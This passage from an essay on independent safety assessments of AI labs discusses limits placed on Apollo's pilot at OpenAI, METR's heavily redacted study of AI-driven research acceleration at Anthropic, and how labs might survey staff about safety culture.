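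OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list. Some limits are reasonable, since Slack contains trade secrets and private matters, and staff might argue less frankly if outsiders were reading. But employees will probably say less if assessors have to name them to the company first, especially after the October dismissals.

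EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by December 4, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent it from reaching a definitive finding.

The pilots are also short, whereas GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Even continuous assessments would achieve little if executives ignored the results, a danger that Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges. The board could add each assessor's findings to its list of safety recommendations and record what executives did about them.

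### METR's access to Anthropic's evidence

METR had already spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and that METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the team interviewed roughly 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys and data on unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

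METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but the report disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

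That reason is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research could help a less careful rival. But the redactions are a serious loss for readers. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so someone else with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion, and the public can't check. METR did have the right to say which conclusions depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR similarly said that it had flagged any redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

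METR also read a private version of the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

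The public sentence left out most of the doubt, though it wasn't false. The doubt mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. A director who wants to know what a company's posts leave out can compare the private and public versions of a report in the same way.

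### Asking the staff

A survey can reach employees who would never leak, resign or testify, and it can reveal disputes that ended quietly. It can also give a false sense of precision. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. That survey asked about the use of AI models rather than safety culture, but a survey on safety could easily have the same faults.

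Small samples are a particular problem for surveys inside one lab. In the review by Deng and colleagues, 28 of the 161 studies used surveys, with an average of 201 participants from across the industry. A single lab may have only 60 safety staff. Suppose it asks them whether they have held back a serious concern in the past six months, and 10 of the 40 who reply say yes. That is 25% of those who replied, but the figure for the whole team could be anywhere from 17% to 50%, depending on the other 20. The team's figure is probably toward the higher end, because people who are afraid to raise a concern may also be afraid to answer the survey.

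Specific questions work better than general ones. Staff may say yes to "Do you feel able to speak up?" out of politeness, but the board can check answers to "Did you get a written reason the last time someone overruled you?" against the list of recommendations. The lab should put the same questions to product and capabilities staff, since a problem that everyone reports may have nothing to do with safety. Someone outside the company should collect the answers and avoid publishing results for very small groups, because a manager could easily guess who had complained in a team of four.
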